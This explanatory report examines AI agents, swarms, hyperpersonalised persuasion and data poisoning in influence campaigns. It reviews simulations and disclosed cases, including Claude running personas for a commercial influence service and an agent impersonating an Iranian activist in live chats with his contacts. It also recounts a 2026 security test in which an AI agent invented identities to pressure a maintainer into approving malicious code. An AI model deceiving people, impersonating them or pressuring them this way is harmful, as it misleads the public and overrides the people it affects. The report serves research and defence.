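# Agentic AI, hyperpersonalised persuasion and poisoned training data as threats to the information environment

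## Influence campaigns and the routes by which content reaches people

An influence campaign is an organised effort to change what a group of people believes or does, usually with its sponsor hidden. Governments, political parties and firms for hire run such campaigns against foreign and domestic publics. Operators can use AI agents to run accounts with little human direction, and language models to write a different message for each person from data about that person. They can also plant text online so that chatbots repeat it, which is called data poisoning when the text is meant for a model's training data. These campaigns take place in the information environment, which consists of the sources, platforms and AI systems through which a population gets its information, and the content in them.

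Some researchers define that last term more broadly. In European-Security's *Disinformation is one problem among many in the information environment*, Alicia Wanless, who directs an information environment project at the Carnegie Endowment, also includes the people who process the information and the relations between them and their tools. The narrower sense is enough to trace content from an operator to a reader.

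Influence campaigns are more often called influence operations in the research literature. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define them as covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience. The definition applies whether or not the message is true and whoever is behind it. A campaign can spread accurate news stories under a false name, so it need not involve disinformation, which is deliberately false content. Some operators aim to persuade, while others want to rouse people who already agree with them or distract readers from a story.

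### The steps of a campaign

A persuasion campaign has to get through five steps. The operator makes the content and places it somewhere. Members of the target audience then have to see it, believe it, and act differently as a result, such as by voting another way, staying at home or turning up at a protest. Goldstein and colleagues use a similar chain for campaigns that use language models, running from building the model through access and dissemination to belief formation. Splitting dissemination into placing content and having it seen is useful because the target audience may never see what is posted.

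Gains at one step of a campaign can be lost at the next. An operator who publishes ten times as many posts, each reaching a tenth as many people, gets the same exposure as before. Making text easier to produce therefore helps a campaign only to the extent that writing was limiting it. Goldstein and colleagues name other limits on existing campaigns: too few accounts to fake popularity, arguments that clash with what the audience already thinks, and quick discovery by the platforms.

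Observers can occasionally trace people's behaviour to an influence campaign. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation closely linked to the government, used fake American accounts on Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. People attended, and the events would not have happened without the IRA. The effect of the 1980s Soviet campaign that blamed the US government for creating HIV is harder to judge. A 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans believed the claim, but two decades after the campaign, that belief may have had several sources.

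### Three routes to an audience

The most familiar route is the social media feed. Ranking software predicts which posts a user will click, like, answer or share, and puts those near the top. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), algorithms optimised for engagement amplify polarising and emotionally charged content. An operator can exploit this by writing posts that provoke real people, or by faking engagement with accounts that like and repeat one another's material. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the second method as the classic one and says it has relied heavily on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. Once ordinary users share a post, it reaches people who have never heard of the account that wrote it.

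Direct messages and conversations bypass the ranking of content. IRA staff posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists and wrote privately to members of both groups. The *New York Times* and Israeli researchers documented Iranian agents joining small Israeli WhatsApp groups and Telegram channels to spread divisive material. Operators who contact people this way can answer their objections. This used to be labour-intensive, since every conversation occupied a person who knew the language and local manners, and a misused idiom could expose the operation.

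Chatbot answers are the newest route by which content reaches people. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the UN panel. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) argues that generative AI is changing how people discover information and come to believe it, as well as how they produce it. An operator using this route aims to shape the chatbot's answer before the reader asks the question, and how they could do so depends on where the chatbot's answers come from.

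The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model, the trained network, from the system that people use. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. A user might ask such a system whether the tap water in Ostrey, an invented town, is safe to drink.

Part of the answer goes back to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers collect an enormous amount of text from across the internet, filter it and remove duplicates. The model then repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and after each miss the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This continues for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. Suppose a few dozen of the pages are about Ostrey, including a council notice, a newspaper story about a burst main and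 a forum thread on the taste of the water. These pages slightly change the model's weights, making some continuations of "tap water in Ostrey" likelier than others, but the model does not keep the pages on file as a library would.

A model fresh from pretraining might follow the user's question with another question, as a forum page would. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, then rewarding outputs that human raters prefer and penalising those they do not. The model then answers politely and may suggest calling the water company. Hardly any of this training concerns Ostrey, but it affects how confident the answer sounds when the model has little relevant information.

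Neither stage can supply last week's test results, so the system uses retrieval to get them. It searches the web when the user asks a question and adds passages from the pages it finds to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Retrieval keeps a chatbot current without repeating pretraining, which would be slow and very expensive.

A false report of contamination in Ostrey could get into the answer through the model's weights, if enough copies were online when the developers collected their data, or through retrieval, if the search finds a page containing it today. Its effect on the weights lasts until further training changes them, while a retrieved page affects answers only as long as the search still finds it.

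### What an AI agent is, and where each threat acts

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps with little human direction. The tools might be a web browser, a memory that persists between sessions, or control of a computer. Engineers call the software that connects them to the model scaffolding. In *Reckoning with AI Agents*, Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert distinguish agents, which act, from ordinary generative AI, which creates content. A chatbot asked for ten posts about a water scandal only writes them, while an agent with the goal of spreading the scandal could also publish them from several accounts, read the replies and change its approach the next morning.

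No sharp line separates the two. Simon and colleagues place agents on a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end and a self-driving car near the other. They cite four ways in which systems differ: how independently they act, how much they can affect, how complicated their goals are and how wide a range of tasks they handle. A tool that drafts posts for a human to approve scores low on independence, even if its maker calls it an agent.

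In an influence campaign, AI agents mainly make and place content. They take over work that the Internet Research Agency (IRA) paid people to do. An AI swarm, in which many agents with lasting identities pursue a shared goal, would extend this to whole groups of invented people. Agents can also push a post up the feed with fake likes and replies, though real users may still not look at it. Hyperpersonalised persuasion tailors messages to each person. It is meant to make more readers believe the message, but it does not change how many people the operator reaches. Data poisoning aims to change the answers chatbots give. If it works, the operator does not need to find an audience, because people come to the chatbot with questions.

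### The Russian operation on Twitter in 2016

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) ran the best-measured campaign from before generative AI on Twitter, now X, ahead of the 2016 US presidential election. People wrote the posts and ran the accounts. Schroeder and colleagues use this campaign as their baseline. In their summary, 70% of the content reached only 1% of users, and researchers detected no change in opinions or turnout. The original study's findings are similar but not identical.

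In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied 1,496 American Twitter users who had agreed to link their accounts to a survey. The polling firm YouGov questioned them in April 2016 and again just before the election, and asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers then collected every post made over eight months by the accounts these users followed, about 1.2 billion in total, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

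About 63% of users had at least one Russian post in their timelines, which scales up to roughly 32 million Americans. Most of these posts arrived through retweets by ordinary accounts, and by election day retweets made up 75–80% of exposures. But 1% of respondents, only about 15 people in this sample, accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. An exposure is one post in one person's timeline, so this does not mean that the top 1% saw 70% of everything the IRA wrote.

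Everyone else had few Russian posts in their timelines. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent had about 4 a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the median respondent had none. The IRA apparently aimed to help Donald Trump, but its posts went largely to people who needed no persuading to support him. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their timelines as Democrats or independents did.

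Researchers use two units to report how much an influence campaign changed people's minds. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. A candidate who rises from 50% to 51% has gained one percentage point, although that is 2% more voters. This unit suits votes and other yes-or-no outcomes. For attitudes, which surveys measure on different scales, researchers divide the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's answers are. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, a shift of 3 points is 0.1 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations moves a person from the exact middle of the group to ahead of 58% of it, and a shift of 0.05 moves them ahead of 52%.

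Eady and colleagues found relationships of about 0.05 standard deviations between exposure and changes in opinion on eight policy issues and political ideology. None was statistically distinguishable from zero in a direction favourable to Trump. Because a null result does not prove that there is no effect, they also tested how large an effect the data could rule out. They could exclude effects above 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation. Exposure was associated with a change of −0.18 percentage points in the vote for Trump (90% interval −1.15 to 0.78).

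The top of that interval, 0.78 points, is almost exactly Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, so the numbers alone do not quite rule out an effect of that size among Twitter users. But only about a fifth of Americans used Twitter, so a 0.78-point effect among them would be less than 0.2 points across all adults, if nobody else changed their vote.

Eady and colleagues did not test turnout separately. They counted not voting only as part of a combined outcome, together with switching candidates and voting for a third party. Their data show which posts appeared in a person's timeline, not which ones the person read, and the posts were not assigned at random, so they do not call their estimates causal. They also left out images and videos and looked only at Twitter. Jack Holmes, a writer at *Esquire*, complained that Facebook had been the campaign's main focus and that studying Twitter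 was like studying "a minor stream to learn about the Mississippi River", the Columbia Journalism Review reported. Facebook estimated that 126 million users could have seen Russian content on its platform over two years. The researchers note that Facebook had about 3.5 times as many American users as Twitter, which makes the proportional reach similar, but similar reach does not guarantee similar effects. They also acknowledge that the operation's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked.

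### Output, exposure and effect

The IRA produced a large amount of content, and 32 million people potentially had some of it in their feeds. But substantial exposure was confined to a small group that was already sympathetic, and the measured effect was close to zero. Nobody could have inferred that effect from the volume of output. Yet researchers usually have to rely on clicks and shares, which Goldstein and colleagues call inadequate proxies for influence.

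SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) defines influence more strictly, as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign. Requiring a change in behaviour is arguably too strict, since a changed belief is also an effect and experiments can measure it. But the comparison is essential, because without it an operator who posts to people who already agree will look very persuasive.

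Investigators of live campaigns can seldom make that comparison, so they grade how far a campaign spreads. The best-known method, which Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale*, looks at how many platforms a campaign touches, whether mainstream media pick it up, and whether it leads to a policy response or a call to violence. It suits campaigns that need to go viral. According to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, it misses conversations between one person and an AI system, fake members who settle into a community, and information held inside the models themselves. A private chat or a chatbot's answer may change someone's mind without leaving any public trace, such as the share count on a post in a public feed.

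## What makes an influence campaign agentic

An influence campaign is agentic to the extent that software, rather than a person, decides what the campaign does next. The amount of AI-written text is a poor guide to this. Suppose an operator wants the people of Ostrey to believe that their tap water is contaminated. In the least automated version, the operator asks a chatbot for twenty posts, picks the best six and publishes them by hand, so the model replaces only a copywriter.

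A scripted pipeline removes the manual work. Every hour, a program prompts the model for a new post and sends it to one of fifty accounts. This can run for months without human involvement, but a programmer fixed every step in advance. If the council publishes a clean test result, the pipeline keeps posting about contamination.

An agent chooses its own next step, so it might find the test result, look up the laboratory and start asking who paid for the test. In a swarm, many agents work together. One might pose as a worried mother and another as a retired plumber. If the plumber's question about the laboratory gets a lot of engagement, the others start asking it too.

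*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a paper about risks in Africa, divides this range into four levels. At the lowest level, people use models to write, translate or vary messages. At the second, human operators still largely direct coordinated personas with distinct identities. The third level is adaptive campaigns, in which agents respond to engagement and change their messages or targets with less supervision. At the highest level, which the researchers consider speculative, systems also revise their own intermediate objectives. A flood of AI-generated political content is not a swarm under this scheme, nor are fifty accounts that repost central messages on a timetable.

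### The definition of an AI swarm

The best-known definition of an AI swarm is the one that Schroeder and colleagues published in *Science* in January 2026. It gives a malicious swarm five properties:

- Its agents keep persistent identities and memories.
- They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people say back.
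- They need little human oversight.
- They can operate across several platforms.

Most of these conditions exclude a familiar kind of operation. Varied content rules out older botnets that post one slogan everywhere, adaptation rules out scripted pipelines, and the lack of oversight rules out troll farms whose staff have better tools. The platform condition matters less, since a swarm confined to Facebook would presumably still be a swarm. None of the five conditions requires deception or harm. A company's clearly labelled customer-service agents could meet them all, so the word "malicious" has to depend on something else, such as a hidden sponsor, invented identities or the goal itself.

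Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues rework the list into five dimensions that a campaign can have to different degrees: multiplicity, coordination, persistence, adaptation and collective agency. Collective agency means that the system divides up tasks, shares information and shifts effort with less continuous human direction. For example, a campaign whose thirty personas remember every conversation but wait each Monday for the operator's instructions is high on persistence and low on collective agency. An investigator can report this without first settling whether the campaign is a swarm. However, the researchers set no cut-off, so two investigators could agree on every dimension and still disagree about whether to call it a swarm.

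Grading also shows how little of this is peculiar to AI. The Ethiopian government has organised what researchers call a "media army", alongside paid activists, influencers and supporters abroad. According to Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, the people in such networks already divide up roles, coordinate narratives and adapt to events. An organisation like this could add AI one job at a time, and there might be no clear point at which it became a swarm.

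### Documented and projected capabilities

Schroeder and colleagues name five advances that matter for influence operations, of which human-level mimicry is the best documented. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) reports that models with some extra training can imitate an individual user well from five to ten examples of that person's writing. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people identified conversations written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, just 59% of the time. The claim that agents will use this skill to evade platforms' detectors is a projection.

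Round-the-clock operation needs little evidence, because software can run continuously. Schroeder and colleagues also forecast that agents staying in a community for long enough could gradually change its language, symbols and identity. Programs can already map who follows whom and which topics are rising, but the researchers cite no campaign in which a swarm used such a map to choose vulnerable communities and enter them with tailored appeals.

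They claim that one adversary "could" operate thousands of coordinated personas, which adapt locally and periodically synchronise with a central node. The evidence comes from groups of language models in laboratories, including the simulations described below. The idea that swarms might develop into loosely governed societies with their own norms is more speculative.

Self-optimisation is the most speculative of the five when applied to swarms. Advertisers routinely run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a message to different people and keep the one that does better. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms with enough data may run millions of these tests and spread the winning versions faster than any human team could.

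### Three hard cases

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes a type of campaign called cyborg propaganda. An organiser sends an instruction through an app to, say, five thousand supporters. A model writes each of them a different caption in their own style, and they post it from their own verified accounts with a couple of taps. This does not meet the *Science* definition, because the identities belong to real people, who must approve every post.

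A campaign can still be agentic at the level of strategy when people approve each post. In the systems that Kunst and colleagues describe, software tracks how posts perform and feeds the results back to the organiser, and an autopilot mode lets AI pick divisive issues and draft the instructions. Hardly anyone then chooses the strategy, even though thousands of people approve the wording. Approval means even less when a single employee signs off posts for invented personas. Reviewing 5,000 posts at ten seconds each would take nearly 14 hours, so it matters how many drafts that employee rejects.

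Whether cyborg propaganda is manipulation is a separate question, and Kunst and colleagues give both sides. Its defenders can compare it to a trade union, because citizens whose posts would otherwise go unnoticed pool their influence. It also helps people who write badly, and everyone may edit the draft. Critics can object that readers mistake thousands of posts coordinated by one hidden organiser for independent opinions. The researchers would accept the union comparison only if poor groups could use the tools on similar terms to rich ones, participants could see who funds and directs the campaign, participants could substantially rewrite the text, and the organiser was identifiable and had to disclose its spending as other political actors do. They judge that commercial tools meet none of these conditions. Part of their evidence is the vendors' marketing, which shows what vendors promise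 better than how people use the products.

A disclosed assistant that helps citizens write to officials is easier to classify. Schroeder and colleagues accept that such tools, if openly labelled and free of impersonation, might help people take part who otherwise lack the time or language skills. A thousand letters from one assistant may sound alike and arrive in the same week, but they have no shared objective, because each writer has their own. One way to distinguish an honest assistant from a campaign tool is to check whether it will also write the opposite letter for a user who holds the opposite opinion.

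The third case is a sudden protest by real people. If a government doubles the fuel tax overnight, thousands of people may post the same slogan within an hour, copy one another's jokes and change their message when a minister replies. From outside, this can look more coordinated than a careful swarm of AI agents would. The protest is not an agentic campaign under the definition, because no AI agents are involved, but the posts alone may not reveal who controls the accounts. Observers can mistake an agentic campaign for a protest or a protest for an agentic campaign, and opponents of a genuine movement can discredit it by calling its members bots.

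### What agents have done in simulated campaigns

Researchers cannot ethically release a swarm on the public, so they build campaigns in which the audience is simulated too. The simplest study, *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025), tests only the writing. It used four small models that can run on a good home computer, where no AI company can monitor them. Olejnik gave them eight personas, such as a sarcastic, aggressive far-right one, and 180 discussion threads from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. In half the trials the model was given only the opening post, and in the other half it was also given the comment that had changed the original poster's mind and had to reply to that comment. In each trial the model could only write one reply. It had no account, no memory of earlier threads and no contact with the other models.

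The four models produced 11,520 replies and refused none of the requests. One of them, acting as judge, gave the replies median scores of 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5 for staying in character. When the extreme personas had an argument to answer, the share of their replies that the judge rated as strongly ideological rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%. The judge gave its own replies the lowest scores for staying in character, so favouritism is not an obvious problem, but no human checked the ratings and nobody measured whether the replies would persuade anyone. Olejnik concludes that fully automated production of influence content, the bottom of the ladder, is within reach.

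Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) studied coordination in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, presented at the WWW conference in 2026. They put 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, on a simulated version of X. Ten were campaigners instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts, and half of these users opposed the campaign's views. At each of 50 steps, an agent saw up to 100 recommended posts, its own past activity and the response to its earlier posts. It could then post, comment, repost, like or follow.

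The researchers varied what the campaigners knew. In one condition they knew only their goal, and in another they also knew who their teammates were. In the most structured condition they met privately every five steps, reviewed figures on how their posts had done and proposed tactics, which a coordinating agent reduced to a top five. The researchers ran each condition three times.

| Average result | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
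|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaigners' posts (ordinary users: 0.61–0.63) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaigners reposted (ordinary users: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Reposts by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

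Similarity and overlap have a maximum of 1, which would mean identical content. Much of the coordination was present even among agents that knew only the goal. They gave 82% of their reposts to fellow campaigners, presumably because those accounts praised the candidate. Ordinary users reposted more as the campaign became more organised, but they did not comment more, and the audience did not become more diverse. The private meetings produced familiar tactics, such as boosting posts that were doing well and agreeing on shared phrases.

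Orlando and colleagues stress that agents needed little help to coordinate, since telling them who their teammates were worked nearly as well as letting them plan together. Their appendix weakens this claim in two ways. It describes the prompt that named the teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination", although the main text says that the agents received no coordination guidelines. It also says that a random number generator governed the selection of actions and the model supplied the content, so the agents had less control over their next step than the word "autonomous" suggests.

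*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a whole campaign, from studying the audience to evaluating the results. Its main experiments have 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 campaign agents, called operators. Each campaign ran 13 times, and each run was paired with one that had the same civilians but no operators. The software also handled a larger test with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators. Each operator sees a limited view of the platform and private guidance from a manager agent. The operator proposes one action at a time, and the software checks it against the rules for the current phase. The manager cannot post, but it sees summaries of the campaign's activity and of how far the civilians' beliefs have moved.

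Those beliefs are numbers from 0 to 10. When a civilian encounters a post, a language model rates how relevant and persuasive it is and which way it points. A fixed formula then sets the change in belief:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's openness to change × a discount for repetition × an update rate × direction × the judge's confidence

With a persuasiveness of 0.6, trust of 0.5, confidence of 0.8, an update rate of 0.1 and everything else at 1, one post moves the civilian by 0.024 points. Doubling the update rate would double the shift.

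Compared with the paired runs, one campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points. All three differences were statistically significant, which here means only that the simulation reliably produces them. Their size depends on an update rate that the researchers chose, and the researchers state that their figures do not estimate real-world persuasion.

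None of the three studies contains a complete swarm. The small models only wrote text, the hashtag campaigners stayed on one platform, and the operators in *IO Factory* followed a sequence of phases that people had designed.

### From a simulation to a real platform

Concluding from these results that a swarm would succeed on a real platform requires first assuming that people would see its posts. The simulations made the posts easy to see. The hashtag campaigners held a fifth of all accounts, and half of every agent's recommendations came at random from accounts it did not follow. *IO Factory* had one operator for every ten civilians, a ratio that would require 5 million operator accounts on a platform with 50 million users.

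The next assumption is that simulated users react like people. In *IO Factory*, a language model decides what the civilians post and share, but the fixed formula decides whether a post changes their beliefs. In the campaign against public institutions, 90% of the exposures that the software evaluated changed a belief, a rate that is hard to imagine in a human audience. When a model does generate the reactions, they depend on which model is used. People tend to rate a claim as truer once they have seen it repeatedly. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested for this effect using 336,000 ratings from four small models playing social media users. One model showed the effect, and another rated repeated claims higher on everything, including how interesting they were. A third showed no effect on truth ratings, and the fourth fitted neither pattern.

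Trivial choices by the researchers can also change a simulation's results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. They described the same character in different layouts, such as a paragraph or a table. Changing the layout shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points in one model and by 1 point in another. Two of these researchers, Jinyi Ye and Emilio Ferrara, also worked on the hashtag simulation, which used a single model. Other work points to systematic errors. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that simulated users may vary less than real ones, and *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) cites large replication projects in which simulations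 exaggerated effect sizes.

Ye and colleagues still accept the simulations, with modest checks, as a way to find possibilities worth studying, but ask for much stronger tests before anyone uses them to explain why something happens or to guide policy. Modest checks are enough to suggest that agents with a shared goal may boost one another without being told to, but not to claim that a swarm would shift an election.

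A swarm's accounts would also have to survive moderation. Orlando and colleagues describe a recommendation system but no moderator, and Olejnik and colleagues leave moderation to future work. This omission favours the swarm, because its advantage over a botnet lies in identities that build up trust over months, and a ban destroys that trust. The hashtag campaigners would also have been conspicuous, because their posts were far more alike than those of ordinary users, and better organisation made them slightly more alike. Some of this similarity comes from the setup, in which all ten promoted one candidate, but real campaigns have a message to promote too. Agents instructed to vary their wording might be less conspicuous, though perhaps they would convey the message less effectively.

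Finally, a swarm can adapt only if it can tell what is working. The manager in *IO Factory* can see how far beliefs have moved. A real operator can't, and has to rely on signals such as likes, shares and replies, in which small differences are mostly noise. If 1% of viewers click on one message and 1.1% click on another, an operator would need roughly 160,000 views of each to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. Millions of such tests would need more views than any covert campaign is likely to get. Agents can also mistake engagement from other agents in the campaign for success. One hashtag campaigner's stated reason for wanting to repost a message was that "it has already gained engagement from several teammates".

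Human participants would remove some of these obstacles. Their accounts are genuine, their friends already follow them, and they know which arguments sound wrong locally. This local knowledge matters most in languages that models handle poorly, including many African languages, although automated moderation is also worse in those languages for the same reason. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues therefore expect mixed teams of people and AI to appear before fully autonomous swarms. In October 2026 they saw no clear evidence that such swarms were running influence operations at scale.

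## How far real campaigns have used AI agents

Influence campaigns have used language models since at least 2023, but in most known cases people still decided what the campaign would do next. The evidence comes from researchers who study public accounts, AI companies that investigate their own users and, occasionally, leaked files. Researchers can see a campaign's posts but have to infer which software wrote them. AI companies can read the prompts, often before anything goes online. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, acknowledges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that they can't see what happens once the campaign is live.

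Anthropic and OpenAI both use Nimmo's six-category Breakout Scale to grade how far a campaign spread. A Category One campaign stays within one community or platform, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. A Category Two campaign reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms. The higher categories progress from real audiences on several platforms to mainstream coverage and, at Category Six, a policy response or violence.

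### Early cases

Researchers found one early AI-powered botnet because its operator had not filtered out ChatGPT's refusals. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a stock phrase from those refusals, and found it in posts from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that about three quarters belonged to people sharing something a chatbot had written. Some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious websites. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 did so, and the researchers named this network fox8 after one of the sites. The count excludes any bots in the network that never posted the phrase, since the search could not find them.

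The fox8 accounts posted stolen selfies, replied to one another and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. ChatGPT apparently wrote much of their text, but Yang and Menczer could not see the prompts, so they could not tell how much it also controlled what the accounts did. The average account had 74 followers, about 14 of them from the same network. AI-text detectors could not reliably distinguish these accounts from human ones, although their dense links to one another made them stand out.

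The five campaigns that OpenAI exposed in 2024 were political, and none rated above Category Two. All mixed AI-written material with human work. According to KQED, Nimmo, who investigated the campaigns for OpenAI, argued that AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, which was distribution.

*Generative propaganda* (2025) provides better evidence of what a language model adds, because it compares the same propaganda outlet, a state-affiliated website with ties to Russia, before and after the outlet adopted one. After the change, the site published more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. Other changes at the site, such as new staff or more money, may also have contributed to these differences. The experiment does not show how many people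 the site reached, because participants read articles the researchers gave them.

### A service in which Claude directed the personas

In these early cases the model mainly wrote text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service in which Claude also made decisions. The operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts, based on the client's political aims. It also wrote the comments in the appropriate language, wrote prompts for image generators and judged the resulting pictures.

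The operator sold the service and kept a separate set of political narratives for each client. Claude made real decisions, but they were much narrower than dropping a message that is not working or looking for a different audience. The service belongs somewhere between coordinated personas and an adaptive campaign on the four-level scale of Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues.

According to Anthropic, the personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, and none of their content went viral. Engagement can mean as little as a persona liking a stranger's post, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people read what the personas posted. The operator wanted long-term contact with real users and pushed fairly moderate views, so the lack of viral posts doesn't mean the campaign failed. Anthropic could observe Claude's part directly, so its account is good evidence of what the AI did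 but weak evidence about the audience.

### The GoLaxy documents

A leak in 2025 suggested that GoLaxy, a company based in Beijing, had gone much further. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University published files from the leak that August in an archive called *The GoLaxy Documents*. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that the leak comprised 399 pages in Mandarin, including slides, technical diagrams and internal briefings. Benson, who speaks Mandarin, was sceptical at first but became convinced after studying them.

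In the files, GoLaxy describes a system that collects millions of data points from social media, builds psychological profiles from them, and uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to run personas, each designed for a particular target. The personas are meant to hold conversations and adjust to the replies, so a working version would be both an agentic campaign and an example of hyperpersonalised persuasion. It would not by itself show that detailed profiles make messages more persuasive.

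The files contain profiles of at least 117 Republican members of Congress, 2,000 other American public figures and thousands of right-wing influencers. They indicate that GoLaxy's personas were already active in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and possibly in the United States. Benson found that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had set up the company, which had nearly 1,000 employees and, by its own account, ties to military and civilian intelligence.

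GoLaxy denied the allegations when the *New York Times* asked about them. Around the same time, the researchers watched pages disappear from its website, including a whole section on its relations with government. The deletions suggest that the company wanted to hide those relations, but it might have wanted to do so even if it had never run a persona in Taiwan.

The profiles are reasonable evidence that GoLaxy collected data on American politicians, but not that a persona ever contacted one. The evidence for the deployments is the company's own description of its work, and a company seeking contracts has good reason to present a prototype as a finished product. To confirm an operation, investigators would need to link accounts on a real platform to GoLaxy and find out whether anyone replied to them.

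BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a smaller vendor in Istanbul, advertised far more than it is known to have achieved. It sold what it called a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem" for use in Malaysian elections. Anthropic could see part of the system because its developers had used Claude to build it. The system did exist, with about 1,000 fake X accounts, profiles of all 222 parliamentary constituencies and a control for setting how many artificial views a politician should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. But the only evidence for the views was the vendor's own dashboard, and Anthropic found no sign that the content had reached genuine communities.

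### Nine operations that used Claude

The Malaysian platform is one of nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Operation | What Claude did | What people did | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts; advised on whom to dismiss | Chose topics and talking points; ran the station | Four |
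| About 70 fake news sites run from France | Wrote and rewrote articles | Took sides according to who was paying | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | Helped build and run the software; rewrote news | Sold the service; set targets | Two |
| Russian state media | Drafted articles, captions and voiceovers | Edited, published and broadcast them | None given |
| Three Iranian state institutions | Wrote plans, manuals and posts | Set the doctrine; distributed the content | Three |
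| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Wrote headlines, stories and image prompts | One person ran the scripts | Three |
| Iranian opposition network | Posed as a real activist; profiled people in Iran | Approved content through a committee | Two |
| Kenyan political posts | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | Supplied topics, arguments and hashtags | One |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to UAE officials | Wrote briefings, testimony and profiles | Wrote the master instructions; funded about 300 accounts | Three |

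The Bangladeshi operation needed the least human attention. A program sent Claude requests, each for 15 headlines, 3 invented stories and 15 image prompts. The known output of at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories would have taken about 100 such requests. A second script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube well in advance. The operation was a scripted pipeline rather than an agent, although Anthropic calls it semi-autonomous. Claude filled in a template, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the program reacted to events or viewers.

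The Iranian opposition network was much more like a swarm. Anthropic links it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, and reports that at least four of the people involved worked for media outlets of the movement's political wing. They shared an agent called Viktor, which ran on Claude and kept long-term memory files listing banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. These files let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session. Anthropic notes that with such central files, an operation's members also don't have to coordinate with one another.

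In one episode, the operators copied an activist's Telegram account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The accounts impersonating him also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The operation involved lasting memory, an assumed identity and immediate reactions to what people wrote, but it did not meet the *Science* definition of a swarm because a committee approved content and managers reviewed it. Anthropic could not establish how much genuine engagement the network's amplifying accounts attracted.

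The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused. The case is hard to classify because the agent used a standard tactic of influence campaigns although nobody was running such a campaign.

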